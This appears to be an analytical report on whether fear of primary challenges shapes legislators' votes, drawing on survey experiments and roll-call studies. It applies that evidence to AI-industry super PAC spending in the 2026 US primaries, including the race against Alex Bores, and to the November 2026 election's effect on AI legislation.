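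The survey reminded legislators of their state's current gas tax, asked what tax they would set, and then offered them a bill halfway between the two. In Arkansas, where the tax was 22 cents a gallon, a legislator who wanted 40 cents would see a bill setting it at 31. Anyone who cared only about the policy should have voted yes. But 23% of the 257 state legislators in the final analysis voted no, according to the Institute for Policy Research's *Why Do Legislators Reject ‘Half-Loaf’ Compromises?*. Across the book's surveys of state legislators and city officials, 13% to 23% rejected such compromises.

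In the working paper, legislators who expected a lot of punishment from voters for compromising were 22 percentage points more likely to vote no than those who expected none. Republicans were 23 points more likely to vote no than Democrats. The researchers also randomly varied the party of the bill's sponsors and whether a sponsor argued in moral terms, but neither made legislators more likely to reject the bill.

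The researchers could not randomly assign legislators' fears, so the link between expecting retribution and voting no may not be causal. The survey asked about retribution only after legislators had said how they would vote, so some who had said no may have cited their voters to justify that answer. The vote was hypothetical, and only about 5% of legislators responded.

In later in-person surveys, state legislators mostly feared primary voters rather than general-election voters or donors. Votes in Congress fit this pattern. *Primary Voters as the Source of Punishment*, a chapter of the book, reports that House Republicans with more Tea Party supporters in their districts were more likely to vote against compromise bills between 2011 and 2015. The Tea Party was a conservative movement that opposed compromise and often threatened primary challenges. But districts with many Tea Party supporters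 probably also elected members who disliked compromise themselves, so fear may only partly explain these votes.

The legislators' fear is partly justified. In experiments with the public, most voters, including most primary voters, rewarded a legislator for compromising. But about a third of primary voters were members of the legislator's party who opposed the particular compromise, and they punished a legislator who supported it. A legislator could lose votes overall if this third cares much more about the issue than the rest.

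A few holdouts can stop a popular bill. Suppose 70 senators would prefer a federal AI law to none, and the bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster. If 13% of them vote no because the bill gives them too little, it gets about 61 votes and advances. If 23% do, it gets about 54 and fails.

The sponsor of a bill to protect the San Rafael Swell, an area of canyons in Utah, withdrew it in 2000 after House members who wanted stronger protection added a ban on off-road vehicles in parts of the area. The Swell didn't get wilderness protection until 2019. Anderson and colleagues use the case to show what legislators can lose by holding out for more, although they don't show that fear of primaries caused the members to hold out.

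### Votes before and after a primary

States hold congressional primaries on different dates from March to September, so researchers can test whether members vote differently once their own primary is over. In June, a Texas Republican may already have won renomination while a Florida Republican is still campaigning for it. In *Do Primary Elections Exacerbate Congressional Polarization?*, Fowler and Fu (2026) compared how members who had and hadn't yet faced their primaries voted on the same bills from 1995 to 2022, using about 7.1 million individual votes from the House and 844,000 from the Senate.

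They called a vote extreme if a Republican took the conservative side or a Democrat took the liberal side, which House members did 78% of the time. In simplified form, their model for member *i* and bill *b* is:

*Extreme*(*i*, *b*) = *β* × *After*(*i*, *b*) + member effect + bill effect + error

*After* is 1 if the member's primary had taken place when the bill came up, and 0 otherwise. The member effect accounts for some members being more extreme than others, and the bill effect accounts for how each party tends to vote on each bill. *β* therefore measures how a member's voting changes after the primary, compared with members of the same party who have not yet had theirs.

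| Members | House: fall in extreme votes after the primary, in points (standard error) | Senate: fall in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.23 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.29) |
| No primary challenger | 0.15 (0.10) | 0.49 (0.45) |
| Any primary challenger | 0.39 (0.13) | 1.56 (0.58) |
| Well-funded challenger more extreme than the member | 0.91 (0.35) | 1.21 (1.30) |

These effects explain very little of the division between the parties. House Republicans took the conservative side 55 percentage points more often than Democrats. If members of both parties always voted as they do after their primaries, that gap would shrink by 0.46 points, or about 1%. The estimates are larger for members with a challenger, as one would expect if fear were the cause, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

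The method measures only the fear that fades once a primary is over. A House member who has just won a primary faces another in two years, and may not want to look insincere by changing positions between them. To check this, Fowler and Fu looked at members who were unlikely to run again, judging by their age and how competitive their districts were. These members' votes changed only slightly more than those of members in general.

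Fear of a primary could still have a large effect on a few votes even if its average effect across all votes is small. If primary voters notice only one vote in a hundred, and fear makes members 23 percentage points more likely to take the extreme side on it, the average effect is 0.23 points. In the House, the estimated effect was slightly larger on close votes but no larger on the majority party's priority bills. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether the effect is concentrated on certain votes.

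Fowler and Fu also found little sign that members vote more extremely to discourage challengers from entering. House members became about 0.24 points more likely to cast an extreme vote after the deadline for entering had passed, when they no longer had that reason to do so. Fear of a primary may still affect what members do outside roll-call votes. Fowler and Fu cite a 2023 study by Richard Barton in which members with an extreme primary challenger were more likely to cosponsor partisan bills.

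### Whether primary rules make a difference

Introducing primaries does not appear to have made members of Congress more extreme. *Primary Elections and Partisan Polarization in the U.S. Congress* (Hirano, Snyder and colleagues, 2010) examined seven states that made primaries compulsory between 1938 and 1976. Compared with others in their parties, these states' members became slightly more moderate, by 0.04 in the Senate and 0.08 in the House on a scale that runs roughly from −1 to 1, though only the House change was statistically significant. But members may have feared the party insiders who previously chose nominees just as much as they later feared primary voters.

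Hirano and colleagues also tested whether senators were more extreme in states where primary challenges were more common. They measured how often primaries for lesser statewide offices, such as treasurer, were contested. They did not use senators' own primaries because a senator who takes extreme positions may scare challengers away. They found no reliable relationship but could not rule out a fairly large effect on newly elected senators.

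Opening primaries to more voters also has little consistent effect on how moderate the winners are. In *A Primary Cause of Partisanship?*, McGhee, Masket and colleagues compared nearly 18,000 state legislators between 1992 and 2010, when state parties changed their primary rules 22 times. Democrats elected under fully open primaries were 0.22 points more moderate than those elected under closed primaries, less than a quarter of the 0.96-point gap between the parties in a typical state. Republicans showed no clear difference. Legislators in both parties were slightly more extreme when primaries admitted independents but not members of the other party.

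McGhee and colleagues gave each legislator a single score for the whole period, so their results cannot show whether sitting legislators changed position when the rules changed. Their study provides much more evidence about whether the rules affect who gets elected than about whether fear of a primary changes how legislators act.

Top-two primaries should reduce the fear of a challenger from one wing of the party, because an incumbent can also seek votes from everyone else. Fowler and Fu cite a 2020 study by Christian Grose, which found that nonpartisan primaries like these elected more moderate legislators and led incumbents to moderate. In Fowler and Fu's own data, members in states with nonpartisan primaries did not become less extreme once their primaries were over, which suggests that the primaries had not been making them more extreme. But so few states use such systems that the estimate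 cannot rule out an effect several times the House average.

McGhee and colleagues studied an earlier test of a related system, the blanket primary. Every voter could choose among all parties' candidates, and the leading candidate from each party advanced to the November general election. The Supreme Court struck the system down in 2000, forcing Alaska, California and Washington to adopt more restrictive rules. Of the parties in those states, only California's Democrats became more extreme afterwards.

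### Whom primary voters resemble

In *Primary Voters Elect Most of Congress. They're Not Like Most Americans*, an analysis for Unite America, Cerrone (2026) compared all US adults with the 7% who voted in primaries that effectively decided House seats in 2024.

| | All adults | Voters in decisive primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 39% | 11% |
| Moderate | 47% | 11% |
| Liberal | 20% | 29% |
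| Conservative | 33% | 60% |

*On the Representativeness of Primary Electorates* (Sides, Tausanovitch and colleagues, 2020) seems to contradict this. Using turnout records and five surveys from 2008 to 2014, it found that primary voters had backgrounds and policy views similar to those of other voters in their party, in both open and closed primaries.

The two analyses use different comparison groups, so both can be right. Suppose a district has 400 Republicans, 75% of them conservative, 300 Democrats, 10% of them conservative, and 300 independents, 30% of them conservative. Overall, 42% of the district is conservative. If 100 typical Republicans vote in the primary, 75% of the primary voters will be conservative, which is the same share as in their party but far higher than in the district.

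Cerrone's comparison shows how far a member who follows primary voters may depart from what the district as a whole wants. The comparison by Sides and colleagues is better for judging whether primary voters want something different from the party's other voters, whom the member also needs in the general election.

Primary voters could also put more pressure on legislators without being more extreme than other voters, if they care more about policy. Burden and Kim tested whether they do in *Differing Voter Criteria and Primary Polarization*, using national surveys from 1988 to 2020. Views on abortion and government spending predicted choice for president more strongly among primary voters than among people who had not voted in a primary. The differences on health insurance and aid to Black Americans went the same way but could have been due to chance. Burden and Kim measured how people voted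 in November, so the results only suggest how primary voters choose between primary candidates.

### The Republicans who crossed Trump

In December 2025, 21 Republicans in Indiana's Senate joined Democrats to reject a congressional map that Trump wanted. Trump endorsed challengers to seven of them, and at least five of the seven lost their primaries in May 2026, according to Good Morning America's *Trump-backed candidates beat at least 5 of 7 Indiana GOP senators* (2026). WFYI's *Trump-backed challengers defeat Indiana senators who blocked redistricting push* (2026) puts spending in support of the challengers at about $9 million. No more than one Republican state senator had lost an Indiana primary in any earlier year since 2010, according to Ballotpedia's *Record high number of Republican senators lose Indiana primaries* (2026).

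Two members of Congress who had crossed Trump also lost that month. Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who had voted to convict Trump at his 2021 impeachment trial, finished third with about 25% of the vote. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who had pushed for the release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, lost to a challenger Trump had picked. That race cost more than $32 million, a record for a House primary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump-backed Ed Gallrein defeats Thomas Massie in Kentucky* (2026).

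These defeats show that crossing Trump can end a Republican's career, but not how often it does, because Trump and his allies chose whom to challenge. In Indiana they targeted only some of the 21 state senators, and not all 21 were up for election because terms there are staggered. Medill (2026) reports that candidates Trump backed had won about 95% of the year's decided primaries. Many of them would probably have won without his backing.

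The threat had failed to deter the legislators who were later defeated. Trump's administration had spent months pressuring Indiana's senators before the vote, according to Talking Points Memo, yet more than half of the Republicans voted no. The pressure may have persuaded some senators to vote yes, and the defeats may make the next threat more convincing.

Primary rules may have contributed to Cassidy's defeat. Louisiana had recently stopped Democrats from voting in Republican primaries, which cost him potential supporters, as Michigan Public's *How single-party primary elections are reshaping Congress* explains. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, another Republican who had voted to convict Trump, won in 2022 after her state adopted a primary open to all voters, in which the top four candidates advance. But Murkowski had unusual personal support, having won as a write-in candidate in 2010 after losing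 the Republican primary.

Before 2026, primary challenges had become more common but not more successful. Robert Boatright, a political scientist at Clark University, counted House primaries in which the incumbent got 75% of the vote or less. The average rose from 26 per election year in the 2000s to 67 in the 2010s and 2020s, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Do Primary Elections Promote Extremism in U.S. Politics?* (2014), which Boatright has since updated. Only four House incumbents lost primaries in 2024. Boatright concludes that incumbents' fears reflect what they hear about primaries more than what happens in them. But defeats could be rare partly because frightened members avoid votes that would provoke a strong challenger.

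### What a primary threat over AI would need

Trump could threaten Indiana's senators because Republican primary voters follow him and a recorded vote showed who had defied him. Neither condition holds as clearly for AI. Republicans and Democrats are each divided on AI, so a challenger can't easily accuse an incumbent of betraying the party. Trump supports preemption, but more of his own voters opposed the 2025 ban on state AI laws than supported it. The Senate also voted almost unanimously to remove the ban, so challengers had almost no disagreement to campaign on.

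If primary voters' views on AI resemble those of their party's other voters, as Sides and colleagues found on other subjects, primaries give legislators no particular reason to oppose regulation. Primaries may also give them little reason to support it, because primary voters may care less about AI than about the issues Burden and Kim studied, which have divided the parties for decades.

To make a primary threat credible, an organised group would have to tell voters what the incumbent did on AI and persuade enough of them to vote on that basis. Opponents of data centres are probably closest to being able to do this, because they live near one another and can name the officials who approved a project. Supporters of frontier safety laws are more scattered. Contested primaries in safe seats draw about 97,000 voters on average. If 2,000 supporters in one such district voted against an incumbent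 over a bill, they would make up about 2% of the vote, and most incumbents win by far more than that.

Money can partly make up for a small following. In 2024 pro-Israel groups spent heavily against Democrats who had supported a ceasefire in Gaza, and in 2026 they spent $9 million against Massie. A well-funded group can make a legislator fear losing a primary over an issue that few local voters would raise themselves, and the AI super PACs are trying something similar.

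Citizens who want AI legislation can also try to reduce a legislator's fear of a primary. A member who favours strict rules may reject a weaker bill because supporters of strict rules might see a vote for it as a betrayal. Constituents registered with the member's party could call to say they would accept the weaker bill. *Rejecting Compromise* also describes an experiment in which state legislators said they would be more likely to compromise in a private meeting than in a public one, so it may help to say this in private rather than at a town hall.

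Callers should first check whether the bill is a partial victory, which is harder to judge for an AI bill than for a fuel tax. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would limit state laws, so a member who votes against it may be protecting stronger state rules rather than acting out of fear of a primary.

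## AI policy in the 2026 primaries

Two rival super PAC networks with backers in the AI industry spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to an analysis of Federal Election Commission records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, who narrowly lost to another supporter of the same AI safety law. Nearly all the other candidates they backed won, but most would probably have won anyway. The spending may matter more because it could lead other politicians to conclude that trying to regulate AI would end their careers.

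### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants Congress to set one national framework for AI. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman, the investor Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir. It has an affiliate for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. It gave each affiliate $10 million in spring 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

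Public First, run by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, began a few months later to counter Leading the Future. The network consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Carson has fought federal preemption but told CNBC that preemption would be a natural part of a comprehensive federal law. In July 2026 the network announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress, as Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported.

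Unlike super PACs, nonprofits don't have to name their donors, and Public First Action doesn't. Anthropic disclosed its $20 million donation, which it barred the nonprofit from spending on elections. The restriction may limit election spending less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that gets money for public education can spend more of its other funds on elections. Carson told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic's donation. Public First PAC's publicly disclosed donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

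The networks say they have raised more than they reported in their filings. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 but reported only $50.1 million for that year, according to Particle News. The rest was probably pledges. Public First said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026.

Most of the ads barely mention AI. In the early primaries, both networks mainly ran ads about subjects such as immigration, Trump and health care, which they expected to win more votes than AI would.

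### The model borrowed from crypto

Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a network of three super PACs that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Three weeks before that year's Senate primary in California, the Democratic candidate Katie Porter learned that Fairshake was about to spend roughly $10 million against her. Porter had spent years raising $30 million for her whole campaign, according to The New Yorker's *SILICON VALLEY'S INFLUENCE GAME* (2024). She had not taken any real position on crypto, and she failed to reach the general election.

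Fairshake was targeting other politicians as much as Porter. A former employee of Coinbase, a crypto exchange, said the group had little interest in explaining crypto. According to Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024), the purpose was "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection".

Spending heavily and publicly against one candidate is a cheap way to deter others, if it works. When that candidate loses, other politicians can't tell how much the money contributed, so some of them avoid AI policy to be safe. If $10 million spent against one candidate leads 50 legislators to soften their positions, the group has spent $200,000 per legislator, far less than it would cost to campaign against them all.

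Fairshake and Leading the Future share methods, a funder and personnel. Andreessen Horowitz funds both, as Duong notes in an analysis for Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Josh Vlasto, who has been a spokesman for Fairshake, also co-leads Leading the Future. After the 2024 elections, Congress passed a law the crypto industry had wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. But Trump also wanted crypto-friendly rules, so Fairshake's spending wasn't the only reason the law passed.

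### Why a winning record can mislead

A group that opposes candidates who are likely to lose will seem powerful even if its spending changes nothing. *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller, 2025) reports that someone with direct knowledge of Fairshake's discussions said the group entered some races for the headlines, "because they knew it might be a sure thing". The article also reports Fairshake's flat denial.

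Mueller found that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby group, its super PAC or its employees also spent money in 61 of the 65 races Fairshake spent on in 2024. In New York, AIPAC's super PAC began spending against Representative Jamaal Bowman on 13 May. Fairshake joined a month later, 11 days before the primary, and spent about a fifth as much. Bowman lost, and Fairshake could count his defeat as a success. Porter may have been another safe target, since she got about 15% of the vote, less than half the share of either candidate who advanced.

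Suppose two groups each oppose 20 candidates. One picks candidates who are already likely to lose and has no effect on their races. The other picks candidates in even races and makes each of them 10 percentage points more likely to lose.

| Candidates opposed | Chance each would lose anyway | Effect of the spending | Expected defeats out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely losers | 90% | None | 18 |
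| Even races | 50% | 10 points | 12 |

A political group with no influence can have a better record than an influential one if it opposes candidates who were already likely to lose. Crowded primaries have many such candidates. In New York's 12th district, for example, seven of the eight candidates were certain to lose.

Supporting likely winners also raises a super PAC's win rate. By early July, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of their 26 primaries, and Public First's had won 10 of 11. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, says that AI super PACs mostly back incumbents. About 97% of House incumbents who sought renomination in 2026 got it, so a group that backed randomly chosen House incumbents would have done about as well as Leading the Future. Leading the Future also supported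 some challengers and former members, which makes its record a little more impressive.

White's *Election results* counts crypto and AI super PACs together. These super PACs got the primary result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats (91%), but only 72% of their money went to the winning side, so they did worse in the races where they spent more. Those races were probably also the closest. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November.

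### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores has represented part of Manhattan's Upper East Side in the New York State Assembly since 2023. Before that he was a data scientist, and worked for Palantir until he quit because, he said, he was concerned about its work on immigration enforcement. He was the RAISE Act's lead sponsor in the Assembly. In a June 2025 poll, 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*.

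In November 2025, before the governor signed the act, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. It objected mainly to his original version, which would have allowed fines of up to $30 million instead of $3 million. Within hours, The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large tech companies, presented the attack as proof of Bores's commitment to AI safety.

In an early ad, Leading the Future's network argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public. That argument was poorly suited to Manhattan Democrats, most of whom probably supported the law. Bores also faced attacks over his old job at Palantir, a more awkward subject among voters who opposed Trump's immigration policies. Jobs and Democracy PAC paid for ads defending him, according to Political Bytes (2026). Lonsdale,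 Palantir's co-founder, was helping to fund the campaign against Bores.

At a debate on 4 June, Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, suggested that Bores would be beholden to the tech companies helping him, according to Fortune (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied that the fight was between people who wanted to regulate powerful companies and people who didn't.

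Lasher made it hard to present the race that way because he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. He also had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into supporting him. Carson said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way", although groups on Carson's side were spending more than $10 million to elect Bores.

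### How much the groups spent

Published totals for AI-related spending on the race range from $15 million to almost $28 million, mainly because the counts stopped on different dates and included different groups. The running totals below come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and The Verge Today.

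| Date in 2026 | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $0.45 million |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| Around the primary | $8.4 million | $19.4 million |

The last row adds up to about $27.8 million, which matches Rogelberg's $27 million after rounding. Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two main networks, so if the attacks cost $8.4 million, Public First's network spent about $12.9 million. The other $6.5 million or so of the total came from separate groups that supported Bores, including a super PAC connected to Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic. The $15 million figure dates from the day before the primary and covers only groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

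The Leading the Future network spent about $8 million against Bores. He and his supporters often said it was spending $10 million, the amount its donors had pledged at the start.

Bores's opponents outspent his supporters by about three to one until March, but his supporters spent more than twice as much overall. Most of their money arrived in the last few weeks, when an extra ad probably changed few minds. Smith's estimate from Iowa's Senate primary, about $130 per net vote, doesn't apply here. At that price, the $11 million advantage would have gained Bores about 85,000 votes in a primary where only 108,000 people voted. Television ads and mailers in a single district soon reach the same people repeatedly.

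### The polls and the result

The published polls don't show a steady rise or fall for Bores.

| Poll in 2026 | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman, 4–9 February | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% | 33% |
| Schoen Cooperman, 22–25 February | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| Public Policy Polling, 26–27 February | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
| Hart Research, 9–13 March | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 31% |
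| Honan Strategy Group, 16–22 April | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| Emerson College, 16–17 May | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| **Result, 23 June** | **34.9%** | **38.9%** | **10.9%** | **6.1%** | |

Leading the Future released the second of these polls and Public First released the third. The two polls took place within a week of each other, but Bores's support differed by 9 points between them. With samples of 300 and 608 people, the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The pollsters probably sampled different kinds of voters or asked different questions, and each network had a reason to publish numbers that suited it.

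Lasher won with 41,940 votes to Bores's 37,637, a margin of 4 percentage points. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had switched to him. Schlossberg came third with 11,719 votes. George Conway, a lawyer and prominent critic of Trump, came fifth, although he raised more money than any other candidate.

Voters cast 107,890 ballots, about 50% more than in the Democratic primaries in two nearby districts, the 7th and the 13th. The fight over AI may have brought some people out, but turnout would probably have been high without it, because the 12th has the highest income per person of any district in the country and people with high incomes vote more often.

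### Did the attacks work or backfire?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, thinks the attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Calvin argues that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

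The backlash brought in money. Larsen said his decision to help Bores "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" against candidates who favoured regulation. Its effect on votes is less clear. Bores rose from 9% in early February to 35% in June, but Lasher, whom no AI super PAC was attacking, rose from 8% to 39% over the same period. Both leaders were bound to gain as undecided voters made up their minds and the less popular candidates faded. In Public First's own poll, Bores already had 20% in February, the same as in the Emerson poll in May.

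The opposite view is that Leading the Future made an example of Bores and that legislators will now avoid AI policy. Bores warned of this in The Nation's *Alex Bores* a week before the primary, arguing that every other politician would learn from the outcome whether anyone could hold AI in check. He was asking for votes, so he had reason to make the stakes sound high, but people who weren't running had the same fear after he lost.

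Leading the Future probably did not decide the race by itself. In early March, when it had spent less than a quarter of its eventual total, prediction markets already had Lasher well ahead. Still, the margin was so small that almost any factor could have decided it, including the attack ads, Bloomberg's money, Nadler's endorsement or rivals' complaints about Anthropic. The network did not boast about the result, which Calvin took as a sign that it knew it hadn't caused Bores's defeat. It may instead have wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

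Kovacevich thinks neither side got much for its money. Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress but got another supporter of AI regulation, and Public First couldn't claim to have elected a champion of its cause. On the night he won, Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

### Other primaries

In Illinois, Think Big supported two former House members trying to return to Congress, Melissa Bean and Jesse Jackson Jr. Its ads covered their past achievements, such as voting for the Affordable Care Act. Bean won and Jackson lost. Bean also had help from an AIPAC-aligned group that spent $9.8 million on two candidates, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). Her victory is therefore weak evidence of the power of AI money, and it doesn't show what voters in her district thought of AI.

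In North Carolina, Public First's Democratic super PAC spent about $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Foushee won, but she was the incumbent.

Utah voted on the same day as New York. Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop his AI bill, won his state Senate race after criticising AI super PACs and promising to keep working on AI. In a US House primary, state legislator Karianne Lisonbee challenged Representative Blake Moore and campaigned against Stratos, a huge proposed data centre. Moore did not oppose the project but said local people should have a say in its water use. He won the primary.

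Michigan's Democratic Senate primary offered voters a wider choice on AI than the primary in New York's 12th district did. Days after Bores lost, Abdul El-Sayed published a plan under which the public would elect or appoint most board members of frontier AI companies, and a federal agency would evaluate models before release. Asked whether the industry might retaliate, he told The New Republic, "I'm just not afraid of them." Mallory McMorrow, a state senator, had proposed a tax on AI use to pay for apprenticeships. Representative Haley Stevens had published no AI plan. The candidates also disagreed about Israel, and AIPAC's super PAC had spent more than $2 million supporting Stevens, so voters had reasons besides AI to choose between them.

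### Ordinary citizens and large donors

Bores's campaign had raised $3.65 million by 3 June, and outside groups spent more than seven times that amount on the fight over his candidacy. Lasher's campaign had raised $2.6 million by the same date, about a quarter of what Bloomberg alone gave to support him. Most citizens' donations were small compared with these sums.

Some of Bores's donors worked in the AI industry. Transformer's tracker lists 122 contributions to him from employees of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, worth about $357,000, or roughly a tenth of what he had raised. More than half of that money came from Anthropic staff. Twenty-one of the contributions came from employees of OpenAI, whose president was helping to pay for the attacks. In June, Democratic organisers also set up Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers. It had nearly $400,000 at the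 end of that month, compared with $31.5 million for Leading the Future.

Volunteers had conversations with voters on Bores's behalf, which the super PACs couldn't easily buy. On 30 May, supporters gathered in a park in Hell's Kitchen for a "Workers for Bores" day of action. No one measured how many votes such events gained. At the higher of Smith's canvassing rates, closing the 4,303-vote gap would have taken about 4,300 more three-hour shifts. A thousand extra volunteers could have done that in four or five shifts each, but that is a lot of people to recruit in one district.

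There is little sign that many voters chose a candidate because of AI. In a survey of more than 6,000 Americans by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, AI rose in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. Manhattan Democrats had probably heard more about AI than most people in the survey, after months of ads and news coverage, but their votes still split by neighbourhood and age. Lasher did best on the Upper West Side, which he represents in the Assembly, and Bores did best in neighbourhoods with younger residents.

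A voter who cared about AI regulation could reasonably have chosen either Bores or Lasher, since both supported the RAISE Act. Together they won 74% of the vote. The bigger difference between them was probably how much time each would have spent on AI in Congress. Bores had built his campaign around AI and has a master's degree in computer science, so he would probably have written more AI bills and pressed colleagues harder to support them. That could matter a great deal to AI policy, but it is harder to explain in a 30-second ad than a disagreement about a law.

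### How to tell whether legislators are afraid

The 2027 sessions will provide the first good evidence of how Bores's defeat affected state legislators, because state legislatures hold most of their sessions in the first half of the year. If the defeat frightened them, the effect should be largest among those who hope to run for Congress, because Leading the Future has concentrated on federal races. They would sponsor fewer frontier safety bills than they did in 2025 and 2026, while colleagues with no such plans would carry on as before. If the attacks on Bores backfired, legislators hoping to run for Congress would sponsor at least as many, and some would use the threat of AI money to raise donations.

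To test for a deterrent effect, researchers should compare the fines, audits and reporting deadlines in AI bills as sponsors first introduce them, not just count the bills. The Hugging Face break-in happened a month after the primary and gave legislators a new reason to act, which could hide any deterrence in a simple count. Legislators might also respond to the threat by introducing weaker bills instead of none. Leading the Future accepted the weaker RAISE Act, so a cautious sponsor might start from that version.

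If Lasher introduces or cosponsors strong AI bills after he takes office in January, Leading the Future will have spent $8 million to replace one advocate of regulation with another. He is less likely than most members to give in to a threat, because his seat is safe and he has publicly promised not to take orders from AI companies.

Politicians' public actions so far suggest that the deterrent is weak. El-Sayed and Fiefia both openly defied the industry, and Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act a month after Bores lost. But a legislator who was scared out of sponsoring a bill would not announce it and would leave no record, so the public evidence makes deterrence look rarer than it is.

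An anonymous survey could better show whether Leading the Future's spending against Bores deters other legislators. Researchers could describe an AI safety bill to several hundred state legislators and ask whether they would sponsor it, after reminding a randomly chosen half of them how much the group spent. If the reminder made legislators less willing to sponsor the bill, that would be direct evidence that the spending can deter them. If the reminder made no difference, the result would be harder to interpret, because most of them may already have the race in mind.

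## What the November 2026 election decided about AI

The general election of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress and the power to decide which AI bills reach a vote. No primary could have given them that power. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But very few people chose a candidate mainly because of AI, and a national swing to Democrats explains most of the results.

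### What control of a chamber changes

A primary in a safe seat can only replace one member with another from the same party. The general election determines which party has a majority, and the majority party's committee chairs decide which bills get hearings. In the House, the Speaker and the Rules Committee then control which bills reach the floor. In the Senate, the majority leader sets the schedule. House members can bypass the Speaker with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures. These petitions rarely succeed, though Thomas Massie used one in 2025 to force a vote on the Epstein files.

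Ted Cruz, who tied the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws to federal funding, will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in January. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, will probably replace him. She helped file the amendment that removed the ban.

The election's clearest effect is on federal preemption. Democrats should control Congress until January 2029, so Republicans will no longer be able to put a ban on state AI laws in a budget bill and pass it alone, as they tried to in 2025. Any preemption law now needs Democratic leaders to schedule it, which gives Lori Trahan more bargaining power with Republicans as she rewrites the FRONTIER Act.

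Control of Congress helps Democrats less in passing new rules, because Trump can veto them. Democrats had won 259 House seats by early December, with three races undecided, according to Beeton's *Elections Have Consequences* (2026). They would still need about 30 Republican votes in the House to override a veto.

### What Democratic leaders have said

In September, Hakeem Jeffries, whom Democrats have chosen as the next Speaker, urged lawmakers to "act urgently" on AI, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). But four days after the election, ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026) listed healthcare and ending the war with Iran as House Democratic leaders' first priorities.

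Democrats plan many AI and data-centre bills. These would be a sharp change from the Republican Congress, which AsiaOne reports mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it. Beeton notes that some on the left expect little to change, because after the election Democrats kept their existing leaders and supplied votes for a bill to speed up energy permits.

### Whether the primaries mattered more

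In Michigan's Senate primary, Democrats chose Abdul El-Sayed, who had proposed strict AI rules, over Haley Stevens, who had published no AI plan. That choice determined which Democrat's views on AI could reach the Senate. The general election in November, in which El-Sayed beat the Republican Mike Rogers, determined whether the seat would count towards a Democratic majority.

For one voter in a safe seat, the primary usually offers the better chance of changing who wins. No single district decided control of the House either, since Democrats could have lost 41 of their 259 seats and kept their majority. But together, the general-election votes changed federal AI policy more than the primaries did, because the party that had tried to block state laws lost control of the agenda.

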